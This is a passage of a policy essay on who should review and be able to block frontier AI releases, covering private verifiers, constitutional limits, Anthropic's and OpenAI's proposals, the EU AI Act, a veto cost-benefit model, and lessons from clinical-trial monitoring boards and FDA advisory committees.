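Competition among verifiers is most worrying when the developer chooses its verifier. A developer that loses an argument about a threshold can hire a more lenient verifier the next year, and all the verifiers know it. Probably fewer than ten companies would be large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one client could ruin a small verifier. A government could assign verifiers to developers instead, but the bill does not do that.

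The bill's main protection is that a verifier can lose its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier worried about its licence therefore has a good reason to report problems in writing. The under secretary can also order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings.

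Revoking a verifier's licence works best when failures are common enough to count. Regulators of self-driving cars can compare accident rates, but a lax AI verifier might go years without a catastrophe, through luck or because the models aren't dangerous yet. The government would therefore have to spot poor verification from the reports alone. That takes the same scarce expertise that made private verifiers attractive, which is why Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year under either design.

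If there is only one body, developers can't shop around for a lenient verifier, but the body can grow lenient in other ways. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can offend almost any one of them with little risk to itself. An AI body might depend on a handful of developers for most of its income and many of its staff. Nguyen and colleagues worry about "composition drift" on FINRA's board, where public members outnumber industry members but can acquire conflicts of interest over time. On balance, a single body looks safer if it has a veto, because a developer can escape one verifier's veto by finding another verifier. Several verifiers make more sense when their job is to find and report problems.

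### Private bodies and public power

American courts are wary of laws that let private parties govern other private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. An AI body funded by the biggest developers would invite the same objection if it could keep a smaller competitor's model off the market.

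The standard reply is that a private body may help regulate if a government agency supervises it and makes the final decisions. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1940, when it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission decided them. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme for a similar reason. A private company calculated what carriers should pay, but the Federal Communications Commission made the final decision.

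*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned how early the SEC must review FINRA's decision to expel a firm. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of breaking an order to stop mistreating customers, and began a fast-track case that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any government official had considered the matter. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the deadline for seeking review had passed. It let FINRA's proceeding continue and did not rule on whether FINRA's overall structure was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

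A blocked release is less drastic than expulsion, because the developer can keep selling its older models. A short delay while an agency reviews the refusal would therefore have a fair chance of surviving in court, but an indefinite veto with no review would probably be struck down. The agency probably also needs some control over the rules. In 2022 an appeals court struck down a law that gave a private authority power over horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another appeals court then upheld the amended law. Courts have since disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers.

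Agency review can answer much of the constitutional objection, but it takes away some of the speed that made a private body appealing. If every new test needed approval on the SEC's timetable, Hassabis's quarterly updates could arrive two quarters late. Congress could let tests take effect at once and have the agency review them afterwards, as already happens with some FINRA rules. Reviews of refusals are harder to speed up, because the agency needs people who can understand a disputed biological trial in a few days.

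The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the constitutional problem because the power to suspend a model stays with the commerce secretary. Sexton objects that this slows enforcement and exposes it to politics, but a private verifier that could block a release by itself would be much easier to challenge in court.

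## The case for a government power to block

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could suspend a model, however alarmed a private verifier was. People who hold the fifth position think the government should have that power. A government can bind every developer that sells in its territory, including unwilling ones, and punish those that disobey.

On this view, outside review also works better when the state backs it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision because bank examiners can rely on serious government penalties. He does not think the AI industry can restrain itself, and he noted that Amodei had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares despite his worries.

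Governments also know things that developers do not. OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law lists classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons as assets no company can replicate. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) agrees that these assets are real but warns that agencies lack workable arrangements for sharing them with the people who test models.

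The last argument is legitimacy. If somebody has to decide how much danger the public should accept, officials who answer to courts and voters have a better claim to do it than executives who answer to stockholders. OpenAI concedes this in principle in its proposal, which says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules.

### Anthropic's June framework

The most detailed plan for such a power comes from Anthropic, a company it would bind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei compared advanced models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed badly. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, and a government able to block or reverse a release. He had not asked for this in 2023 or 2024 because nobody then knew what form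 the risks would take, and a law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough, mainly because of what the company's Mythos Preview model could do in cybersecurity.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, turns this into proposed rules. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

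A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards (the documents that describe a model and its tests), risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

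The agency could seek fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks. It could also seek a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could have restrictions placed on access to models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to stop the agency from overreaching, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge any remedy through fast judicial review.

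In the hypothetical case, the reviewer's finding that the model has crossed the threshold would not by itself give the agency grounds to act. The reviewer would also have to conclude that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe with the developer's ordinary safeguards in place. Even then, the phrase "as deployed" and the ban on "further" models suit a model already on sale better than one about to be released. The framework provides for regular reviews of risk reports, not approval of each release, so it is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

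The ground about time and access may help her more, because she would have only two weeks before the release and could plausibly say she had been rushed. A developer could not then benefit from handing over its model late.

Under the rule against acting on the agency's own assessment, government scientists can do nothing if they disagree with a qualified evaluator who had good access but wrongly declared a model safe. Anthropic's partial remedy is to rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also says that ideally a government agency would be able to do the evaluations itself. The rule would have to change to allow this, because the agency would then be acting on its own assessment.

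Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A fair answer for now is that the revenue and spending thresholds would spare most start-ups. But a start-up that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic would face all the obligations at once. Khan raises the same concern about OpenAI's plan, under which audits and tests would act as a tollbooth to the top tier.

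### Two other designs

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, wants the government to decide more than Anthropic does. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out six conditions for a federal law:

- Developers may advise on safety standards but must not set them alone.
- The standards must be mandatory, with a government authority setting and enforcing them.
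- A model must pass a substantive evaluation before it reaches the public, and adequate safeguards must cover any dangerous capability it has.
- The law must contain a fair, clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.
- Someone independent must verify compliance. The government would do this at first, and could gradually hand the work to approved private firms while keeping the authority to act if they fail.
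- Federal law may override state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

Anthropic's framework and ARI's proposal differ mainly over who defines what counts as safe. In Anthropic's framework, the developer writes its own safety framework, an evaluator judges the risk, and the agency checks that both have done their work. ARI wants a public standard that a model either meets or fails because, it argues, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to prevent it. A public standard would settle more disputes in advance, but only if somebody can write a good one. In the invented case, the developer and the reviewer disagree about how hard the testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, and a standard could fix the threshold without settling that question.

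OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would give the government less power. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan points out that the requirement therefore constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A developer with two weeks to go would only have to wait for the report or the deadline, and could then release the model regardless of what CAISI had found.

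She also worries that if Congress enacted the blueprint's override of state laws and its federal replacement at the same time, the state laws would disappear years before the replacement worked. Overriding them takes one sentence in a statute, but nobody yet knows how to do the federal tests for loss of control and self-improving AI that would replace them. Any federal bill that overrides state law, including Anthropic's, carries this risk.

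### The June shutdown

On 12 June, two days after Amodei asked for a government power to block models, the government blocked two of his.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had just set up the scheme for voluntary vetting before release. The scheme gave officials no way to stop a release. Amodei called it an incremental step and asked for mandatory testing.

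When the administration wanted to stop Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide the same day. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI says the two steps together created a de facto licensing scheme for advanced AI.

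Supporters of a blocking power see the episode as proof that it can work. A government removed two models from the market within a day, and a large developer obeyed. Neither a lawsuit after an accident nor a critical report from METR could have done that. Supporters also use the episode to rebut the claim that only developers can act fast enough.

Critics of the government's approach point out that export-control law has no threshold for catastrophic risk and does not require an independent evaluation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this area, also exempts most decisions from the usual rules on public notice and judicial review. A company that thinks such a decision is mistaken can negotiate or try a constitutional claim, but it has no ordinary appeal on the merits.

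The government gave an order to Anthropic, which the administration had banned from the Pentagon in February, but made only a request to OpenAI. There may be an innocent explanation, since Anthropic's models were already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not, so a request to OpenAI could have been enough. But a law requiring equal treatment would have made the government explain the difference to a judge.

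Both readings support a purpose-built procedure. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would have had to name one of the four violations and prove it. ARI favors a stronger state than Anthropic does, but it drew a similar lesson and asked for a rules-based system.

### The draft bill

In October Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on the 16th. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington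 to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Independent evaluators would register with the department and notify it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and reporting of serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

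The bill is narrower than Anthropic's June framework in one important respect, although Anthropic said the bill represented it. The framework would let an agency act when an evaluation found a *significant* risk of catastrophe, whereas the bill requires an *imminent* one. Suppose the model in the invented case could help a novice build a biological weapon over eight months of laboratory work. An evaluator might well call that risk significant, but the developer would have a strong argument that it was not imminent, and a judge might have to agree.

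Many of the specialists who read the draft bill disliked it, and thezvi collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, found further hurdles beyond the imminence requirement. The head of the agency would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to that judgment. The bill would also require the court to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, with no equivalent requirement on the other side. Calvin thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does, partly because it seemed designed to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves.

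Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, cited Anthropic's June framework in arguing against the company. In that framework, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores judged the bill weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than the state laws it would replace, so by Anthropic's standard the bill should not have overridden any state law.

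Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also offered the best defence of its weak point, arguing that someone who takes the dangers seriously might still want the shutdown power to be limited, because it is the provision a hostile president could most easily use against a company he dislikes. A company that the government had shut down four months earlier had reason to worry about this.

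Bullock's defence explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but it explains the imminence requirement less well, because a judge can stop an official from acting out of spite whether the legal test is "imminent" or "significant". Amodei later wrote a long public reply to Calvin and, by thezvi's account, agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

### Amodei's second essay

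On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that go well beyond the draft. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the government could then block an internal training run as well as a release. An agency would also stop models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power developers may use for research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. He also asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secretive decisions.

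Parekh observes that this comes close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a model even without an imminent risk. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's draft had made imminent risk a condition of any suspension. The essay also reverses the draft's approach to the states. Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Some critics think Amodei's essay goes too far, and others think it doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. thezvi supports most of the essay's principles but complains that Amodei does not explain what would make the tests binding, since the large developers already test their models and let outsiders test them.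 A power to block would be the obvious answer, but only if the law specifies which result triggers it. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes but specifying no government role or means of enforcement.

Even if Trump would veto a strong statute, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support some narrower measures, including "kill switches" for AI systems.

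### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already includes a power of this kind. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations poses such a risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

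The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If those don't show whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

The Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The act's only stated condition for restricting or recalling a model is that the step be "necessary and appropriate". These are all formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can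 challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

This is a broader power than Anthropic offers the American government, because the Commission can act on its own evaluation without first going to court. It is weaker in another way, because a provider does not need the Commission's approval before release. In the invented case, the developer could start selling its model in two weeks while the Commission was still asking for documents. The act also mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

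The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled a model in the first four months. That is too short a time to tell whether providers are behaving well or officials are reluctant to use the power. A fine may deter less than it seems to, because a company could decide that a few months of sales are worth a fine of 3% of its turnover.

### Political misuse

The most serious objection is that a government that can block dangerous models can also block models it dislikes. A president could punish a company for its politics, or for what its models say about him, and cite safety as the reason. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the White House's conduct so far shows what broad discretion leads to. It adds that AI models produce speech. The model that might help a terrorist also helps people run political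 campaigns, so the power to block it is partly a power to censor.

The Cato Institute would limit the government's power rather than reject it entirely. It wants a threshold "as clear-cut and black-and-white as possible", and likes the one in Anthropic's draft. It also wants the government to defend every shutdown before a judge. It accepts that these protections would slow the response to a real emergency.

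A numerical threshold, such as 50 deaths, gives less protection than it seems to. An official who wants to block a model has to predict the deaths rather than count them after an attack, and a hostile official can make an alarming prediction about almost any capable model. Protection would therefore depend more on the judge than on the number. The judge would need evidence from somebody who does not work for the president, which is a good reason to require an independent evaluator's finding before the government may sue.

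Defenders of a blocking power can also reply that the government already has some power to stop models without one. In June it stopped two with a law written for other purposes. A statute could reduce the danger of political misuse if it set up one fair procedure and prevented the government from blocking models by other means. The draft bill tries to do this by forbidding every other agency to suspend a model. The exact wording of that clause would determine whether a court read it as ruling out another export-control order. Even a well-drafted clause would not stop officials from making informal requests, like the one to OpenAI, that a company with government contracts finds hard to refuse.

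This reply is persuasive but limited. After June, the realistic alternative to a purpose-built power is an improvised one, and a law that makes the government prove something protects a company better than an improvised power would.

But a government can also misuse a blocking power by not using it. An administration might overlook a dangerous model because its developer is a political ally or because it wants to win a race with China. The safeguards in Anthropic's framework do little about this. They let a developer contest a block, but they do not let anyone contest a decision not to act, and if only the agency can sue, nobody else can bring a case when it declines to. ARI says that the consequences of breaking the rules must not depend on "political whims", which applies to leniency as well as spite. A law could require the agency to act when an evaluator reports a significant risk, or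 at least to publish its reasons for not acting. It could also let states block a model that the federal government won't, which Amodei's November principles would largely allow but the October draft would not.

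## Whether a second decision-maker decides better, and what delay costs

A power to block releases is worth having only if the benefit of better decisions outweighs the harm from delay. A good reviewer will sometimes stop a dangerous model that its developer had approved. She will also stop some safe models by mistake, and her review will delay every model, including the many that turn out to be fine.

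### When a veto pays

Take all the releases that a developer has approved, and suppose that an outside reviewer with a veto now examines each of them. Whether the public gains depends on six quantities:

- p, the share of those releases that are wrong, because the model is too dangerous to release as planned;
- s, the reviewer's chance of catching a wrong release;
- H, the harm avoided when she catches one;
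- f, the rate at which she blocks sound releases by mistake;
- D, the cost of one mistaken hold;
- R, the cost of the delay that reviewing adds to every release.

On average, the veto pays when

p·s·H > (1 − p)·f·D + R

The left side is the harm she prevents per release, and the right side adds up the mistaken holds and the waiting.

As an invented example, suppose the delay from one ordinary review does 1 unit of harm (R = 1) and a mistaken hold does 5. The developer is wrong in 2% of its releases, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but blocks 10% of the sound ones. If a wrong release does 1,000 units of harm, the veto prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12 units per release and causes 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 + 1 = 1.49, so it prevents about eight times as much harm as it causes. If a wrong release does only 50 units of harm, the veto prevents 0.6 units per release and causes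 more than twice that. It breaks even when a wrong release does about 124 units of harm.

So if one person pictures a wrong release as an agent that deletes files and another pictures it as a model that helps with a pathogen, they can agree on every other number and still disagree about the veto. The share p matters as much as H. If the developer errs once in a thousand releases instead of once in fifty, the gain at a harm of 1,000 is again only 0.6. No developer has released enough models for anyone to estimate p from its record, so both sides have to guess it.

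H is also smaller than the total harm a model could do, because a hold doesn't prevent harm that would have happened anyway. H is smaller still if a rival is about to release an equally capable model, or if the danger comes from the developer's internal use, which may continue during the hold.

The inequality compares a veto with no review at all. Compared with a reviewer who can only publish her findings, a veto makes a difference only when the developer would have ignored her. Suppose the developer would heed nine in ten of her objections anyway, and the release waits for her report in either case. With H at 1,000, the veto then adds 1.2 to the gain instead of 12, and about 0.05 in losses from mistaken holds that the developer would have overridden. The veto is still worthwhile, but most of the benefit comes from the review.

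### A reviewer who sees only the developer's evidence

People can easily overestimate s because the only mistakes left for the reviewer to catch are those the developer missed. If she reads the same test results and reasons about them the same way, she will probably miss those mistakes too.

Suppose the developer misread its own evidence in ten of thirty wrong releases, and its tests missed the danger in the other twenty. A careful outsider might catch eight of the ten just by reading the file. If she can also run her own tests, she might catch half of the twenty as well, for a total of 18 out of 30, which is the 60% in the example. If she can't, she catches only the eight, and s falls to about 27%.

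With a harm of 1,000, the veto is still worthwhile, since the gain is 5.3. With a harm of 200, it is worthwhile only if the reviewer can run her own tests. The gain is 2.4 if she can and about 1.1 if she can't, against a loss of 1.49. In the invented biological-weapons case, the reviewer found the problem by repeating part of the trial herself. If she had read only the developer's file, she would have had little reason to object.

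Poor access can also raise f. If METR had held a veto and seen only the company's file, it might have blocked Opus 4.6 over Anthropic's argument about automated research. METR accepted that argument's conclusion once it had other evidence. If f doubles to 20%, the cost in the example rises from 1.49 to 1.98.

### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

Nobody has measured whether a second decision-maker makes better decisions about AI safety, or what is lost to delay. Medicine has decades of experience with both binding and non-binding second opinions on dangerous products.

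A data safety monitoring board is an independent committee that follows an ongoing clinical trial. It advises the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, on whether to continue, change or stop it. According to the University of Washington lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a board has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, statisticians and an ethicist, and typically meets once or twice a year.

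The sponsor sets up the board, but the board works under a written charter that states which questions it will answer, what data it will see, when it will meet and what it may recommend. In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA recommends that every member agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the trial enrols anyone.

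The board is often the only group that sees unblinded interim data, which compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo while the trial continues. The sponsor deliberately doesn't look, because knowing the results could influence how it runs the trial. The board therefore knows more than the sponsor about how the drug is doing, and it also has less at stake. An outside reviewer of an AI developer's decisions would rarely know more than the developer, which sees every result first.

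Early results swing widely, so a board that checks the data often enough will eventually see an impressive difference produced by luck. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that did nothing. A fifth of the way through, the treatment appeared to have a statistically significant effect. If a board checks five times at even intervals and applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

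Boards guard against this with stopping boundaries, which they set in advance. At each look, a statistician calculates a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce). A trial with a single analysis at the end usually needs a z-score of 1.96. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, one of the best known, demands much more at first and relaxes as the data accumulate. For five evenly spaced looks its values are:

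| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed to stop | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.0000025 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 0.0113 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 0.0207 |

Each value is the first value divided by the square root of the look's number. The last value is close to 1.96, so the trial loses little power to detect a real effect.

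These values apply to stopping a trial because the drug works. The FDA notes that boards usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm. The inequality likewise implies that a reviewer should accept more false alarms when missing a danger does far more harm than stopping needlessly.

A board has no veto, because the sponsor decides whether to follow its recommendation. Ciolino and colleagues say that boards should generally not treat even their own stopping rules as binding, because a single statistic leaves out too much. *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, the protocol for a trial of nutrition in intensive care, requires a sponsor that rejects the board's advice to send that advice and the sponsor's reasons to the ethics committee. This is close to a duty to answer in writing. According to the University of Washington slides, sponsors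 almost always accept what a board recommends. That is weaker evidence of boards' influence than it sounds, because the most common recommendation is to continue the trial.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the wrong part of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die. By the 1980s, doctors could suppress the extra beats with drugs such as encainide and flecainide. Regulators had approved both drugs for serious arrhythmias, and many cardiologists prescribed them, believing they saved lives. Some thought it unethical to give these patients a placebo.

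The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored a trial of these two drugs and a third, moricizine. The investigators were so confident in the drugs that they designed the trial mainly to detect a benefit. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the monitoring board, at its first meeting in March 1987, demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm.

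In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the two groups labelled only X and Y. Three of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. The board chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs. Because there were so few events, it made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

The gap kept widening, and the trial's coordinating centre warned the sponsor in January. In March the board learned that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It asked the centre to check the treatment codes and collect late reports from the clinics, then met in April. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos. The drugs had multiplied the death rate by about two and a half. The board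 recommended stopping both drugs, and the investigators and drug regulators heard of the recommendation within days.

By then, the trial had recorded only about 15% of the events its designers expected. The board could stop it that early because it had chosen a more permissive boundary than O'Brien-Fleming's. According to the University of Washington, the z-score in April was −3.22, past the board's limit of −2.97. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the limit is −4.562 even after a fifth of the data, so the trial would have continued.

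With hindsight, the board could have acted in September, since the results had already crossed the boundary for harm that it was adopting. According to the slides, the delay came from the decision to stay blinded, which lets preconceptions influence members because they have to imagine what each result would mean. DeMets and Friedman give a good defence of the delay. Some clinics had not yet reported their deaths, and including them would have made the September figures 10 against 22, which was not enough to cross the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial, its evidence would have weakened within weeks.

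The board also took longer to recognise the danger of moricizine. In April 1989 the few results on that drug slightly favoured it, so the trial continued with moricizine alone. The board ended that part in July 1991, after 15 sudden deaths on moricizine and three on placebo during the first two weeks of treatment.

The case is strong evidence that an outside committee can catch a mistake shared by nearly all the experts. Regulators had already given a second opinion on encainide and flecainide, but like everyone else they judged the drugs by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats, while the board could count deaths. But it is weak evidence about commercial pressure, because the sponsor was a public agency with no drug to sell.

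### FDA advisory committees

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, so it holds a true veto. For difficult decisions, it may also consult an advisory committee. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings. The median meeting had 15 members, about half of whom had joined temporarily. Most members are medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, but some represent patients, consumers or industry. They discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, and the agency then makes its own decision.

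Two studies of how often the FDA departs from its advisory committees' votes seem to contradict each other. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time. In three quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers, according to RAPS, a professional society for people in medical regulation.

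*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the 298 votes that could be compared with them. For new drugs, the agency followed 97% of the votes in favour but only 67% of the votes against. When it disagreed with the committee on a new drug, the agency was usually more lenient, approving 20 of the 25.

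Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers tracked the FDA's decisions. Zhang and colleagues counted what the FDA had done within a year of the vote, while Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until November 2022. At one year, Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA had followed votes in favour and votes against at similar rates, 85% and 88%. Later it approved more drugs from both groups. Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median wait was 700 days after a vote against and 74 days after a vote in favour. Companies often produced new evidence during the longer wait. Many of the apparent departures from votes against were therefore approvals that the FDA had delayed.

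High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees improve decisions. The advisers may persuade the agency, but they may also be good at guessing what it already intends, or the agency may arrange the meeting to favour the answer it wants. The agency also chooses whether to consult a committee at all, and it held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. If AI developers could likewise choose when to consult an outside reviewer about their models, they might well do so less and less.

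The most famous disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped both large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail, but later data from one of them looked positive. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted that this trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through a faster route that the committee had not considered. The agency relied on evidence that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which it thought reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues.

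The FDA published a detailed answer to the committee's objections, which it does not usually do when it overrules a committee, according to RAPS. The committee did not stop the drug, but its criticism gave other institutions a reason to hesitate. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited payment to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. This supports the argument for published review without a veto, but the outcome depended on a single buyer large enough to determine whether the drug succeeded, and no AI developer has such a customer.

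### What slow and hasty approval cost

Economists have tried to measure the losses from delay in drug regulation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring American companies to prove that new drugs worked had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients, and had cost patients more than it saved them. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. It is hard to count the patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed, which is also why regulators tend to hear more about their hasty approvals than their slow ones.

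Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Reviews became much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe. On these figures, R had been large, and hiring more reviewers reduced it while causing less harm than it prevented.

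In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Companies later withdrew those drugs for safety reasons several times as often as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the number of withdrawals was small. But the finding suggests a risk in AI proposals that let a release go ahead if the reviewer misses a deadline. She may approve a model she hasn't finished examining, and a hurried approval may be worse than none, because others will rely on it.

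Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the two kinds of error in one calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* By convention, a trial accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that this was too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment. The best figure for that disease was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional standard was too lax.

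A reviewer of AI models could use the same reasoning. It makes sense to block a model on fairly weak evidence that it helps people build biological weapons, but to require much stronger evidence before blocking one that might write insecure code. A law that gave the reviewer the same power and the same test for every danger would get one of these cases wrong.

### What carries over to AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval rules suit advanced AI because developers build models in stages much like those of drug development, and a regulator could put checkpoints between them. The stages match fairly well. A developer decides to train a model, then to use it internally, then to release it, while a drug company moves from small trials to large ones and then to sale. But the evidence available at each checkpoint is much less comparable.

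The monitoring board in the heart trial could count deaths, but there is no agreed endpoint for a dangerous AI model. A reviewer will mostly have test scores, which are a stand-in for the harm that matters, as extra heartbeats were for deaths. A model might refuse nearly every dangerous request in a test and still comply with an attacker who keeps trying. If the developer and the reviewer both rely on refusals, the second opinion adds little, just as the regulators' review added little when they approved encainide.

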